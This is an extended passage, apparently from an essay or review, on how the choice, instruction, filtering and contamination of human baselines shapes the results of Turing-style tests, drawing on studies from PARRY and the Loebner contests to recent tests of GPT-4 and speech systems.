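Studies of moral reasoning have used human writers at several levels of skill. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a study involving Google DeepMind, started with ordinary people. Its 30 English-speaking crowd workers responded to 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a short justification. One scenario asked whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family answered the same questions.

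New participants, who earned five cents for each correct identification, were right 64% of the time when the older model supplied the machine's answers and 71% when the newer one did. The newer model's answers seem to have been more pedantic and repetitive. In a further test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors. Accuracy then fell below 60% in the dilemmas where the person has to do the harm directly.

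Agreement followed a different pattern. Participants agreed more with people about trivial choices and more with the machines about the most personal dilemmas. Length and typing errors affected whether they thought a person had written an answer, but not whether they agreed with it. They also agreed more with answers they *believed* a person had written, so they could prefer a machine's answer while attributing it to a person.

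*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger human answers. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or weren't wrong, and kept the answer that raters ranked highest for each act. If the rankings had been perfect, each chosen answer would have been about 2.4 standard deviations better than the average student's. For GPT-4, the researchers used the first answer to each question instead of selecting the best of several.

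The judges were 286 American adults. They first compared the quality of the paired answers without being told that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed it. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous, among other things. The researchers then revealed that a machine had written one answer in each pair and asked which. Averaged over the ten pairs, about 71% of the choices were correct.

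The quality ratings are based on an idea from Allen and colleagues, who noticed that a machine could fail a moral Turing test by reasoning better than people. In their *comparative* test, judges choose the more moral answer, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. GPT-4 passed this test but failed the identification test, in which judges had to tell which answer came from the machine.

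Aharoni and colleagues suggest that judges may have identified GPT-4 by the apparent superiority of its answers. In their study, however, judges preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly for moral wrongs, such as armed robbery, than for breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. If superiority had been the main clue, the answers about moral wrongs should have been easier to identify, but they were slightly harder. This is weak evidence, because the study included only five acts of each kind. Still, about 70% of the judges said that the answers differed in word choice, and as many mentioned length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes even the higher quality ratings to style.

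Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared AI advice with answers from a representative sample of people and with *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that participants rated GPT-4o's advice above both the ordinary people's and Appiah's.

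They then ran their own comparison with Appiah, using 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. To keep the styles similar, they showed GPT-4 one of his replies as an example. They recruited crowd workers, MBA students and 17 experts (academics and clergy). The average usefulness ratings of GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. When people had to choose between the two, the crowd workers chose GPT-4 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%. Only the crowd workers' preference was statistically clear. Just 11 of the experts made these choices, which is too few to show that experts are indifferent.

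Nobody had to identify the machine, but a second experiment with 642 people measured how much its identity mattered. Before seeing any advice, participants wanted a human expert 72.6% of the time. Another group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled and chose Appiah's 53.2% of the time. Without labels, the figure was 46.3%. People's general preference for a human adviser was thus much stronger than their preference for Appiah's advice.

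### Choosing the level of skill

An expert baseline is wrong for claims about people in general, because most people aren't therapists, poets or members of a national academy and would fail to meet it themselves. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot argues about ethics like an ordinary person should recruit ordinary people and keep their clumsy answers along with the good ones, rather than take only the best of 68 students.

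Many evaluations are meant to inform a particular decision, which determines how skilled the humans should be. A clinic that wants a chatbot to answer questions about medication should compare it with the clinic's own staff, working under their usual time pressure, and count the harmful mistakes each makes. The clinic has little reason to test whether patients can tell the chatbot from the staff unless it intends to hide which one is answering, and patients' preferences matter only if the chatbot's advice is safe.

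A modest baseline can also be the right one. Someone who can't afford a doctor may be choosing between a chatbot and a physician's hurried reply on Reddit. For that person, the replies that Ayers and colleagues used are a fair comparison, though they would be a poor one for clinical use. Similarly, a couple on a long waiting list for therapy might reasonably compare ChatGPT with a friend's advice or no advice, not with the best of seven therapists' replies.

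The decision also affects the choice of judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their results as evidence for copyright disputes, where American courts consider how a use affects the market for the original work. General readers buy most books, so their preferences probably matter more here than those of the 28 trained readers, although publishers rely on expert editors to choose what to publish. For this purpose, the human baseline should be the books that a machine's work would compete with. Fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, which is cheap enough to compete, but readers have compared only passages of up to 450 words.

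## Scripted and formulaic human speech

People at every level of skill sometimes talk in ways that a simple program could copy. A receptionist may answer every call with the same sentence, and neighbours may exchange the same few remarks about the weather for years. Such *formulaic speech*, built largely from fixed phrases, routines or a script, distorts imitation tests by letting simple machines pass as human and by leading judges to mistake people for machines.

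Both errors come from the overlap between what people say and what the machine says. If a stock phrase is equally common in both, the judge has to treat it the same way whoever it came from. A judge who takes it as human lets the machine pass, and a judge who takes it as mechanical rejects the people who used it. In a two-party test, the gap between the human and machine pass rates can't exceed the total variation distance, so the two error rates have a minimum sum:

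share of humans judged to be machines + share of machines judged to be human ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

For the hypothetical scripted group whose distance from the machine was 0.05, the two error rates add up to at least 95%. In a three-party test, the two errors are a single event, because a judge who picks the machine as the human also rejects the person.

### PARRY and its patients

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford built PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoia. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explains that PARRY searched each sentence the interviewer typed for insults, threats or signs of goodwill. The program then raised or lowered three numbers representing fear, anger and mistrust, which helped determine the list of ready-made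 replies it chose from. If it recognised nothing in the sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or brought up a new one.

Evasive or irrelevant replies would seem very odd in ordinary conversation, but from a paranoid patient they looked like symptoms. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, recorded the comments of psychiatrists as they interviewed the program, which the psychiatrists had been led to think was a hospital patient. One psychiatrist asked why it had mentioned the underworld, and it asked in return what information the psychiatrist had on the underworld. The psychiatrist called this "a kind of evasiveness about my evasiveness" and thought it typical of paranoia. When a later reply had nothing to do with the question, the psychiatrist supposed that the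 patient had become too defensive to answer.

In that first experiment, eight psychiatrists each interviewed the program and a real patient by teletype, and another 33 read the transcripts. Both groups rated how paranoid the program and the patient seemed. Fifteen psychiatrists rated the program as more paranoid, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid, and 6 gave them the same score. Colby and colleagues took this as evidence of a successful simulation.

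Colby and colleagues tested two versions of the program, and the pooled totals hide the difference between them. Of the 17 psychiatrists who judged the strongly paranoid version, 11 rated it above the patient and 2 below. Of the 24 who judged the milder version, 4 rated it above the patient and 18 below. Each version differed clearly from the patients, and the pooled result looks close only because the differences ran in opposite directions. The researchers meant the versions to differ and counted the contrast as a success, but it weakens their claim that the program and the patients were alike. The human baseline also consisted of only four patients, one of whom took part four times.

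Colby and Hilf then tested identification directly. They sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and asked which interview was with a patient and which was with a program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. To see whether computer experts would do better, they sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. Across both groups, 49% of the answers were correct.

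These judges could only read the interviews, and the psychiatrists who had conducted them had no reason to ask trick questions, because nobody had told them about the program. Colby and Hilf concede that the program would have failed if experts in both psychiatry and computing had asked the questions.

PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient, would have failed against other human baselines too. Three clinicians who tried early versions diagnosed brain damage rather than paranoia, because the program understood so little English that it seemed inattentive. If they had expected a healthy person, they would presumably have concluded that they were talking to a poor program.

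The real patients weren't reading from a script, and one of them talked vividly about the Hell's Angels having a contract out on their life. PARRY relied on judges accepting stock replies that didn't fit the question as normal for such a patient, which didn't require the real patients to sound formulaic all the time. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse" and recalls a parody by Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA. Weizenbaum announced a simulation of an autistic patient that never responded and could therefore run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The parody relied on a crude stereotype, but its logic is sound, because a silent machine perfectly imitates a human baseline that says nothing.

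### The Loebner contests

The program that won the first Loebner Prize used much the same strategy. This annual contest for human-like chatbots, funded by the businessman Hugh Loebner, began in Boston in 1991. The organisers knew that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so they limited each one to a single topic, such as dry martinis or Burgundy wines. They told the judges to stay on that topic and forbade them to use "trickery or guile". The hidden humans also had to keep to a single topic.

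Joseph Weintraub entered his program under the topic "whimsical conversation", which excused almost any nonsense. The program often just repeated the judge's words with the pronouns changed, sometimes wrongly, yet five of the ten judges classified it as human. Shieber, a referee, asked Weintraub afterwards how he would have exposed it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The rules prohibited both methods, and so excluded the questions that best separate a person from a script.

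Equipment failures left only two humans in the contest. One was Cynthia Clay, a writer whose topic was Shakespeare. Three judges took her for a computer by Shieber's count, or two by the organiser's. At least one of these judges reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Seibel (1992), who read the transcripts and interviewed Clay for *Turing Test, Etc*, found that nearly all the judges had asked what her favourite play was, and that she gave a different answer each time to keep herself interested.

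The judges asked Clay formulaic questions, though her own conversation doesn't sound formulaic. Her expertise partly explains why she didn't seem more human, since an expert can seem to know too much. The format also played a part. When judges can ask about only one subject, and mostly ask obvious questions, a knowledgeable person has few chances to behave differently from a well-stocked database. Clay might have seemed more human if the judges could have asked about her journey to the museum.

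Judges also knew that at least two of the eight hidden parties were human. Since exactly two were, a judge who followed the instructions couldn't classify Clay as a computer without classifying some program as human. The organiser thought this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, but judges took a program for a person only eight times in all.

The contest had dropped its topic restrictions by 2003, but judges still mistook people for machines. Nine judges rated two hidden humans on a five-point scale, and each human received the lowest rating, "definitely a machine", from two judges. One judge gave both humans this rating. The contest's organisers called the hidden humans "confederates", so mistaking a human for a machine became known as the *confederate effect*.

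Shah and Henry's *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* describes a pilot study in which 99 children and adults read conversations from the 2003 transcripts. The readers sometimes mistook the judges, as well as the hidden humans, for machines. This may be because a judge working through stock questions can sound as mechanical as anyone answering them.

Lortie and Guitton (2011), in *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tried to find out what people had done that led judges to mistake them for machines. They identified nine people whom at least one judge had mistaken for a machine in four Loebner contests between 1992 and 2005. Judges made this mistake in 16 of the nine people's 57 conversations, or 28%. The rate for all human participants must have been lower, since the sample leaves out everyone whom the judges always recognised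 as human.

The study is useful because it compares the same people in their successful and unsuccessful conversations. They averaged 20.6 words per message when judges thought they were human and 16.8 when judges thought they were machines. In the unsuccessful conversations they also used fewer long words and fewer articles ("a", "an" and "the"), but they didn't make significantly more mistakes or use significantly less emotional language.

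Shorter, plainer messages were probably closer to what programs of the time could produce. But the judges may have caused some of the difference. Lortie and Guitton found that judges were more aggressive in conversations that ended with a verdict of "machine". A judge who has already decided that the other party is a program may ask hostile or dull questions and get short answers.

### Misidentified humans at Bletchley Park

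Warwick and Shah, in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, publish transcripts from Turing tests they ran at Bletchley Park in 2012 and the Royal Society in 2014. In one, a judge asked a hidden human's name, and the person said they didn't have one. The person also said they couldn't recall going to school or working, had no plans for the weekend and had never been to Bletchley Park, where the test was taking place. The judge decided the person was a machine, and Warwick and Shah think that decision was defensible.

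The organisers had asked the hidden humans not to reveal who they were, which probably explains the missing name. Warwick and Shah suggest that the person may also have thought the question about Bletchley Park referred to an earlier visit. Still, a very basic program could have produced all of these replies, because each is a short denial that depends on almost nothing in the question.

A program at the same event did much better with a borrowed joke, since a fixed phrase can be very convincing if it happens to fit the moment. When a judge asked whether it had been in a Turing test before, it replied with a line based on a Monty Python sketch, asking if this would be the five-minute argument or the full half hour. The judge told the program it sounded "suspiciously human".

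Unusual speech, as well as formulaic speech, can lead judges to mistake a human for a machine. Kevin Warwick took part as a hidden human, and not one of his six judges classified him as human. In the conversation he and Shah published, he jokes about *The Good Life*, a British sitcom about a couple who grow their own food. The judge seems not to have known the programme and decided that Warwick was definitely a machine. His replies were too unusual for that judge to follow, and such replies can look like those of a program that has failed to follow the conversation.

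### Separating the speaker from the script

In all these tests, judges had to guess the speaker from the words. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) separated the speaker from the words by having a person say a chatbot's replies aloud. A researcher in another room fed the participant's side of the conversation to the chatbot and read its replies into a microphone. A trained speaker heard them through an earpiece and repeated them to the participant, face to face. Corti and Gillespie call this combination of human body and machine words an *echoborg*.

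The idea came from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who had used people as the source of the words. He once supplied the answers for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed.

Corti and Gillespie ran three studies, each comparing an echoborg with a chatbot whose replies appeared as text. The studies differed in what participants knew beforehand.

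| What participants knew | What was counted | Text | Echoborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two partners was a chatbot | Participants who correctly identified the human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| The partner was using a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot | Participants who thought the partner was pretending | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Nothing about chatbots | Participants who said they felt they had talked to a computer | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

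The first study was a three-party Turing test. In the echoborg version, two speakers sat side by side, one repeating the chatbot Cleverbot's words and the other repeating what a hidden person had typed. Using a human speaker raised Cleverbot's average rating for human-likeness from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10, but didn't significantly help it pass. The hidden person's rating didn't change significantly. When judges could compare Cleverbot's words with a real person's, they could identify the chatbot from its words alone.

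The second study removed the comparison and gave participants a reason to expect strange replies. Cleverbot produced the words every time. Most participants who read them as text believed this, while most who heard them from a human speaker thought the speaker was making them up.

In the third study, participants thought they were meeting another volunteer for a ten-minute chat. Two thirds of those who saw text said afterwards that they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot, compared with 15% of those who met an echoborg. But 15 of the 20 people who met an echoborg suspected that the speaker had been acting or giving scripted answers, and some thought the study was about shyness or disability. They felt less comfortable than the text group and rated their partner as no more human-like (2.7 and 3.0 out of 10).

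The unwarned participants therefore noticed that something was wrong with the words, but with a person sitting in front of them, they blamed the person's behaviour instead of a program. The samples were small, and Corti and Gillespie point out that people in a laboratory may be unusually quick to suspect acting. Even so, the studies show that "judges took it for human" can mean either that judges believed a human was present or that they believed a human chose the words. With echoborgs, judges usually believed the first but often not the second.

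### Workers who sound like machines

Like Corti and Gillespie's speakers, call-centre workers often speak words that someone else has written. In 2025, Bloomberg's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* reported that callers were demanding to speak to a real person when they were already speaking to one. One worker in Oklahoma said some callers shouted at her and hung up when she began reading her client's approved script.

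These callers made the opposite mistake from the people who met an echoborg. They correctly noticed that the words weren't the worker's own, but they couldn't see her, so they concluded the speaker was a machine. Many had just struggled through an automated system, which would have made them expect another.

Such accounts don't show how often callers mistake workers for machines, or how much the script contributes. A company could find out by having the same workers, and a voice AI, take some calls with the script and others without it, then asking callers whether they had spoken to a person or a machine. If the script is the main cause, callers should recognize the workers as human much more often when they don't use it.

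Short messages may cause similar trouble in online chats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into chat rooms of four. After three minutes, everyone said which of the others were human. They report that people recognised about 66% of the humans, but a caption defines this score differently, so the figure is a little uncertain.

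People's messages averaged 5.3 words, and the AI agents' were more than three times as long. Length was still an unreliable clue, because the agents' shorter messages looked much like human ones. People also sent far fewer messages, which gave the others little to judge them by. Di Maio and colleagues didn't measure how formulaic the messages were, but a five-word message in a chat between strangers is quite likely to be a greeting or a stock reaction.

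### How much human talk is mechanical

A theory by Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch helps explain why scripts are so easy to copy. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), they divide actions by how much the behaviour has to vary. In a *mimeomorphic* action, people try to behave in the same way each time, or wouldn't mind doing so, as when soldiers march in a drill. In a *polimorphic* action, the right behaviour depends on the social situation. Greeting people is normally polimorphic, because a greeting that pleases a friend may offend a stranger. A machine can reproduce a mimeomorphic action just by copying the behaviour, without understanding the society around it.

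A call-centre script turns greetings, apologies and expressions of sympathy into mimeomorphic actions. The company wants every worker to say the same thing, so it removes the variation that would show callers that someone is paying attention. Workers who follow the script sound automated, and their work becomes easier to automate.

The theory is less useful for predicting where machines will fail. Language models now adjust their replies to the situation, and ChatGPT performed competently in open conversation with Finns. Scripted speech still hides the differences between people and machines, but judges may now miss them in unscripted conversation too.

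The economist Robin Hanson argues that much unscripted talk is shallow too. In *Better Babblers* (2017), he writes that after many years of marking student essays, he thinks the typical student mostly learns which words go together. Most students get an exam question wrong when the answer differs from what those associations suggest. He calls this kind of talk "babbling" and finds it in polite conversation, inspirational lectures and the remarks of public intellectuals on subjects they don't understand. A machine that learned only simple associations between words could therefore sound like many people much of the time.

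Sarah Constantin applied a similar idea to readers in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). Text by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, looked normal to her when she skimmed it, and she noticed the contradictions only when she paid attention. She concluded that the model could already pass a Turing test against people on autopilot.

The two essays describe different problems for an evaluator. Hanson's babblers would cause what Zhao and colleagues call a failure of encoding, because their text overlaps with a machine's, while Constantin's skimmers are a case of failed readout. A test that shows small talk to inattentive readers has both problems, and an evaluator would learn very little about the machine from it.

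Shah (2009) quotes her and Warwick's conclusion that the Turing test assumes all humans are "packed" with conversational intelligence. Hanson and Constantin give good reasons to doubt that assumption, but their evidence is mostly their own experience and doesn't show that anyone is shallow all the time. A student who babbles about economics may talk with real understanding about football or a sick parent, and a live judge can look for such a subject. Depth may also help judges less than it did in 2017, since a current language model would probably do well on the exam questions that Hanson's students answered poorly.

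### When a scripted baseline is fair

One could object that scripted talk is real human behaviour. People do read from scripts, recite pleasantries and repeat themselves, and an evaluator who removed all such talk would be comparing machines with an idealised human who is always thoughtful. On this view, a machine that can't be told from a worker reading a script has matched a real person, and the ease of the worker's task shouldn't count against the machine.

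A human baseline should include formulaic speech in roughly the proportion in which it occurs, so a study of everyday conversation should include greetings and talk about the weather. But scripted workers shouldn't be the whole baseline for a claim about conversation in general. They could talk about other things if their company let them, and the script prevents the test from showing whether the machine could do so as well as they can. PARRY's results were limited in the same way. They were evidence about how paranoid patients come across in a short psychiatric interview by teletype, and did not support the idea that the program could hold an ordinary conversation.

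Scripted workers are the right baseline for testing whether a machine can do a scripted job. A company that wants to automate its phone line does not need a machine that can discuss literature. But it should compare whole calls, including those in which workers abandon the script because a caller is upset or has an unanticipated problem.

An overall measure of similarity could easily miss those calls. Suppose the machine's replies match the workers' exactly in 95% of exchanges, and in the other 5% it gives callers replies that no worker would give. The distance between the machine's replies and the workers' is only 0.05, so a perfect judge who saw one random exchange would correctly identify whether the reply came from the machine or a worker just 52.5% of the time.

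## How researchers instruct, filter and record the humans

Researchers tell people how to behave, much as an employer gives a call-centre worker a script. They then choose which recordings to keep and how to present them to the judges, so one group of people can supply several very different human baselines.

### What researchers ask of the human witnesses

Jones and Bergen told their human witnesses to convince the judge that they were human. Other researchers just ask people to talk naturally. That instruction probably gives the machine an easier opponent, even though it sounds more neutral, because someone who is only chatting has little reason to offer a joke or a memory when the conversation stalls.

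Researchers can also tell a person to pretend to be someone else, as the man does in Turing's original game. This makes the comparison with a machine fairer, because both have to deceive the judge.

For *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues ran both versions of Turing's game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. After exclusions, they had 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman and 37 in which GPT-4-Turbo pretended to be human. The woman in the first version and the human witness in the second had to help the judge. The games had no time limit.

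Judges identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%) and GPT-4-Turbo in all but one (97%). A machine passes Turing's criterion if judges identify it no more often than they identify the man, so GPT-4-Turbo failed badly. The small samples hardly matter because the difference was so large. The 95% confidence intervals were about 29% to 59% for the man and about 86% to over 99% for the machine.

The reason GPT-4-Turbo did so much worse than the models in Jones and Bergen's experiments is less clear. Temtsin and colleagues blame the five-minute limit in earlier tests, which they say discouraged judges from asking more questions. Their own games with a machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five minutes. But the length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right, and judges didn't detect Llama or GPT-5 in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games.

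The prompt is a more likely explanation. Its instructions to GPT-4-Turbo were to use formal language, write at most two sentences and ask few questions, but also to make frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's most successful persona wrote slang in fragments. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that this kind of persona explains why GPT-4 passed in 2024, and they may be right. But a student who chats in formal sentences is also odd, and probably easy to spot. The prompt also included an instruction to pause before answering, which a language model can't do on its own, so fast replies could have given it away unless the software added a delay.

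Temtsin and colleagues suggest that future studies could skip the game with the man and use 50% as the benchmark, because the rate at which judges identified him, 43%, wasn't significantly different from chance. This would save a lot of work, but 37 games are too few to show that the two benchmarks are the same. If the true rate for the man were 35%, a machine that judges identified half the time would meet the 50% benchmark but fail Turing's.

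### Imitating a friend

*Who are you?* introduced the Personal Imitation Game, in which people impersonate someone they know. The judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players, both using aliases. One player, the *target*, is a friend of the judge and has been told to converse naturally. The other, the impersonator, tries to pass as that friend. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

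Ten groups of three friends played first, with everyone taking each role once. The researchers then built a system to impersonate a member of their team. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, a personality test and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends played without knowing that an AI was involved.

| Playing the target | Impersonator | Judge chose the player in the target's role | 95% confidence interval |
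|---|---|---|---|
| A friend, as themselves | Another friend | 17 of 30 | 39–73% |
| The system | A friend of the researcher | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| The researcher himself | The system | 13 of 20 | 43–82% |

As the researchers stress, none of these results differs significantly from chance. The system would have needed to win nine of its ten games against the friends for a significant result, and the researcher would have needed to win fifteen of his twenty against the system. The data are compatible with the system imitating him either better or worse than his friends do.

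The human impersonators are still valuable because they show how hard the task is. The system fooled the judge in 7 of its 20 games against the real researcher (35%), while human impersonators succeeded in only 43% of the all-human games. Turing's criterion calls for this comparison, although different people played the two sets of games. By a rough calculation, the system could be anywhere from 36 percentage points worse than a human impersonator to 19 points better.

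The ten games between the system and a friend tested something different, because the researcher wasn't playing and the judge could only pick the better imitation of him. A system could win all such games against friends who imitated him badly and still lose every game against the researcher.

The way the researchers handled the humans may also have helped the system. In the 20 games against the system, the real researcher answered two chats at once, which could have made him slower or less like himself. In the all-human games, an impersonator earned $10 only if he or she fooled the judge, while the friends who competed with the system received $10 whatever the result. If they knew this beforehand, they had less reason to try hard.

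Payment also changed what it meant to talk naturally. In the all-human games, the target and the judge each earned $5 if the judge was right, so the target had a reason to give hints. One biology student described using words from biology to indicate who they were. But the rules barred personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what the judge had given the target for a birthday. This rule kept the game from being too easy, but it also removed the best evidence friends have for identifying each other.

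### Recordings without interruptions

Researchers who use recordings can change the human baseline after the conversations have ended. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud. They recorded 28 speakers talking to the systems in a studio and also collected conversations between two people. In an online game, 397 participants listened to clips, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long, and said whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

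The participants made 2,968 judgments. They called human speakers human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They called the nine systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, so none came close to passing.

The 87% figure for English is less reliable than it looks, because it probably rests on fewer than a hundred judgments. Listeners recognised human speakers only about 70% of the time across both languages, so nearly all the judgments must have been of Chinese clips.

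While choosing the human conversations, Li and colleagues noticed that people often interrupted each other, which many of the systems couldn't yet do. They removed a large share of the conversations with interruptions to keep this difference from biasing the test. Several of their other choices also affected the gap between people and machines.

| Choice | What it removed | Likely effect on the gap |
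|---|---|---|
| Dropping many human conversations with interruptions | A common habit that many systems can't copy | Narrows it |
| Keeping only human conversations in which both people spoke about equally often | Long stories and quiet listeners | Narrows it |
| Evening out the pauses between speakers | Network delays, but also natural differences in timing | Narrows it |
| Dropping conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI, answered in the wrong language or became aggressive | The systems' most obvious failures | Narrows it |
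| Taking some human conversations from acted recordings | Some of the flatness of everyday talk | Probably widens it |

Dropping conversations that contain interruptions could in principle change a result completely. Suppose 40% of human conversations contain an interruption, no machine conversation does, and the two are otherwise identical. A perfect judge in a two-party test would be right 70% of the time. If the researchers dropped those conversations, the same judge would be right only 50% of the time, which is chance.

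The systems failed even with the help of this filtering, which makes their failure more convincing. The filtering would have made a pass less convincing, because it would have shown only that a system sounded like people who wait their turn and speak about half the time, and most people don't talk to their friends that way.

The filtering also limits what the study can show about why the systems failed. Li and colleagues had annotators rate the conversations on 18 traits, including rhythm, use of "um" and excessive agreement. They concluded that the systems understood conversations well but lacked natural rhythm, emotion and personality. None of the traits covers interruptions or the timing of turns, and the researchers had removed most of the evidence about both. Three experts who knew which speakers were human then reviewed the ratings and revised 29% of them. Their knowledge may explain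 some of the difference in ratings between the humans and the systems.

### How much of the human speech was acted

Some of the human conversations were new recordings of volunteers, who used the same opening lines as the people talking to the systems. The rest came from three existing collections, two of them in English.

*DailyTalk* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2022) describes how two voice actors recorded 2,541 written dialogues in a studio. The actors could depart slightly from the script. They were told to convey the emotion marked for each line and to add "uh" or "um" in about half the dialogues, so some of the hesitations in the recordings were requested rather than spontaneous.

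The second English collection, IEMOCAP, is also "acted", according to the University of Southern California's page *The Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture (IEMOCAP) Database*. Pairs of actors perform scripts or improvise, and the university's researchers chose the scenarios to bring out emotion.

In the Chinese collection, by contrast, speakers hesitate, repeat themselves and leave words unfinished without being told where to do so. *Open Source MagicData-RAMC* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes its 351 conversations among 663 speakers, which were recorded on mobile phones and lasted about half an hour each.

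Acted speech could bias the result in either direction. Listeners might find a performance stagey and mistake the actor for a machine. In a test by Lee and colleagues, American listeners rated the naturalness of single lines from the DailyTalk actors, after some audio processing, at an average of 3.83 out of 5, and lines from a speech synthesiser trained on the same recordings at 3.82.

More likely, acting widened the gap, because the actors were told to supply what the systems lacked. Li and colleagues found that the systems rarely used words like "um" and sounded emotionally flat. DailyTalk's actors added such words on request, and IEMOCAP's actors performed scenes chosen for their emotion. The systems might have sounded less flat in comparison with two colleagues having a routine conversation about work.

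Still, acting can't be the main reason the systems failed. In Chinese, where the existing recordings were spontaneous, listeners judged people to be human 70% of the time and judged the Chinese-speaking systems to be human between about 10% and 23% of the time.

### Making the two sides match

Researchers also try to remove differences that are irrelevant to their question. A language model can produce a paragraph in a second or two, so a judge could identify it by speed alone. Jones and Bergen therefore delayed each machine reply by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character (a typing speed of about 40 words a minute), a little reading time and a random pause for thought. They also showed the judge the same typing animation for people and machines, and started it after a random interval so that it didn't reveal when anyone began to type.

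A delay like this can make the judge wait longer for a machine that writes full sentences than for one that plays a terse teenager. Before the random pause is added, a 20-character reply takes about eight seconds and a 200-character reply takes about a minute, which is a fifth of a five-minute game.

Matching the median human response time may not be enough to make a system's timing pass as human. In the Personal Imitation Game, the system took about 25 seconds to respond, close to the human median of 26. But its timing was nearly constant, while people sometimes took much longer, which raised their mean to 35 seconds. None of the six participants who said they had suspected an AI mentioned timing, but a program that recorded the time of every message might have detected the difference quickly.

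Jones and Bergen's 300-character limit on messages hides a model's tendency to write too much. Their ban on pasting text usefully makes it harder for a human witness to copy an answer from a chatbot, but it also stops judges from pasting in long prepared tricks, which were among the judges' most accurate strategies.

Their software also blocked abusive messages. This was a reasonable way to protect participants, but it may have removed some evidence of who was human. In the online game *Human or Not?*, rude or vulgar players were judged human more often than very polite ones.

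Whether matching removes an artefact or a real difference depends on what the researchers are claiming. If a slow network connection causes a two-second silence in a studio recording, the silence isn't part of how the system talks, and researchers should remove it. If the system needs two seconds to answer, callers will hear the same silence when a company puts it on a phone line. An evaluator who edits out this delay can still assess the system's voice and words, but not whether it would pass as human on the phone.

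The same goes for matching the length of replies, as Nov and colleagues did with ChatGPT's medical advice.

### Paid answers that a model wrote

Researchers who make these choices assume that the human data came from humans, which has become harder to take for granted when they pay strangers to write answers online. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They recorded participants' typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and looked for signs that a language model had helped with at least one written answer.

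The researchers suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk had used a language model, although every participant had an approval rating above 98%. They could not confirm this, and some of these people may only have used a model to tidy up their grammar. Each platform's figure comes from only about 50 people, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. The choice of platform can therefore determine whether people wrote most of a "human" baseline.

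The earlier arithmetic shows how much damage this can do. Let P be the distribution of answers that people write themselves and Q the distribution of the model under test. If a share *c* of the collected answers comes from that same model, the baseline is really (1 − c)P + cQ. The difference between this mixture and Q is (1 − c)(P − Q), so

distance from the contaminated baseline = (1 − c) × TV(P, Q).

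Suppose the true distance is 0.5, so a perfect judge in a two-party test is right 75% of the time. With 8% contamination, the figure drops to 73%, a change few studies would detect. With 84%, it drops to 54%, and the model would seem almost indistinguishable from people, mainly because the evaluator had compared it mostly with its own output. If participants used a different model, the effect would depend on how similar the two models were.

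Removing suspicious answers can cause the opposite problem by discarding human ones. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024), people told AI-written answers from human ones with 76% accuracy. If a researcher with this accuracy screened 1,000 answers, 80 of them from a model, they would catch about 61 of the 80 but also flag about 221 of the 920 human answers, so nearly four in five flagged answers would be human.

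These mistakes would probably affect fluent writers most. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who had paid people online to write text, and 44 out of 100 had noticed AI-written responses. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like style and answers that were too fluent or generic. Of the 44, 39% had rejected submissions. A researcher who rejects fluent answers is left with people who write less fluently, and a model will look less human compared with them than it should.

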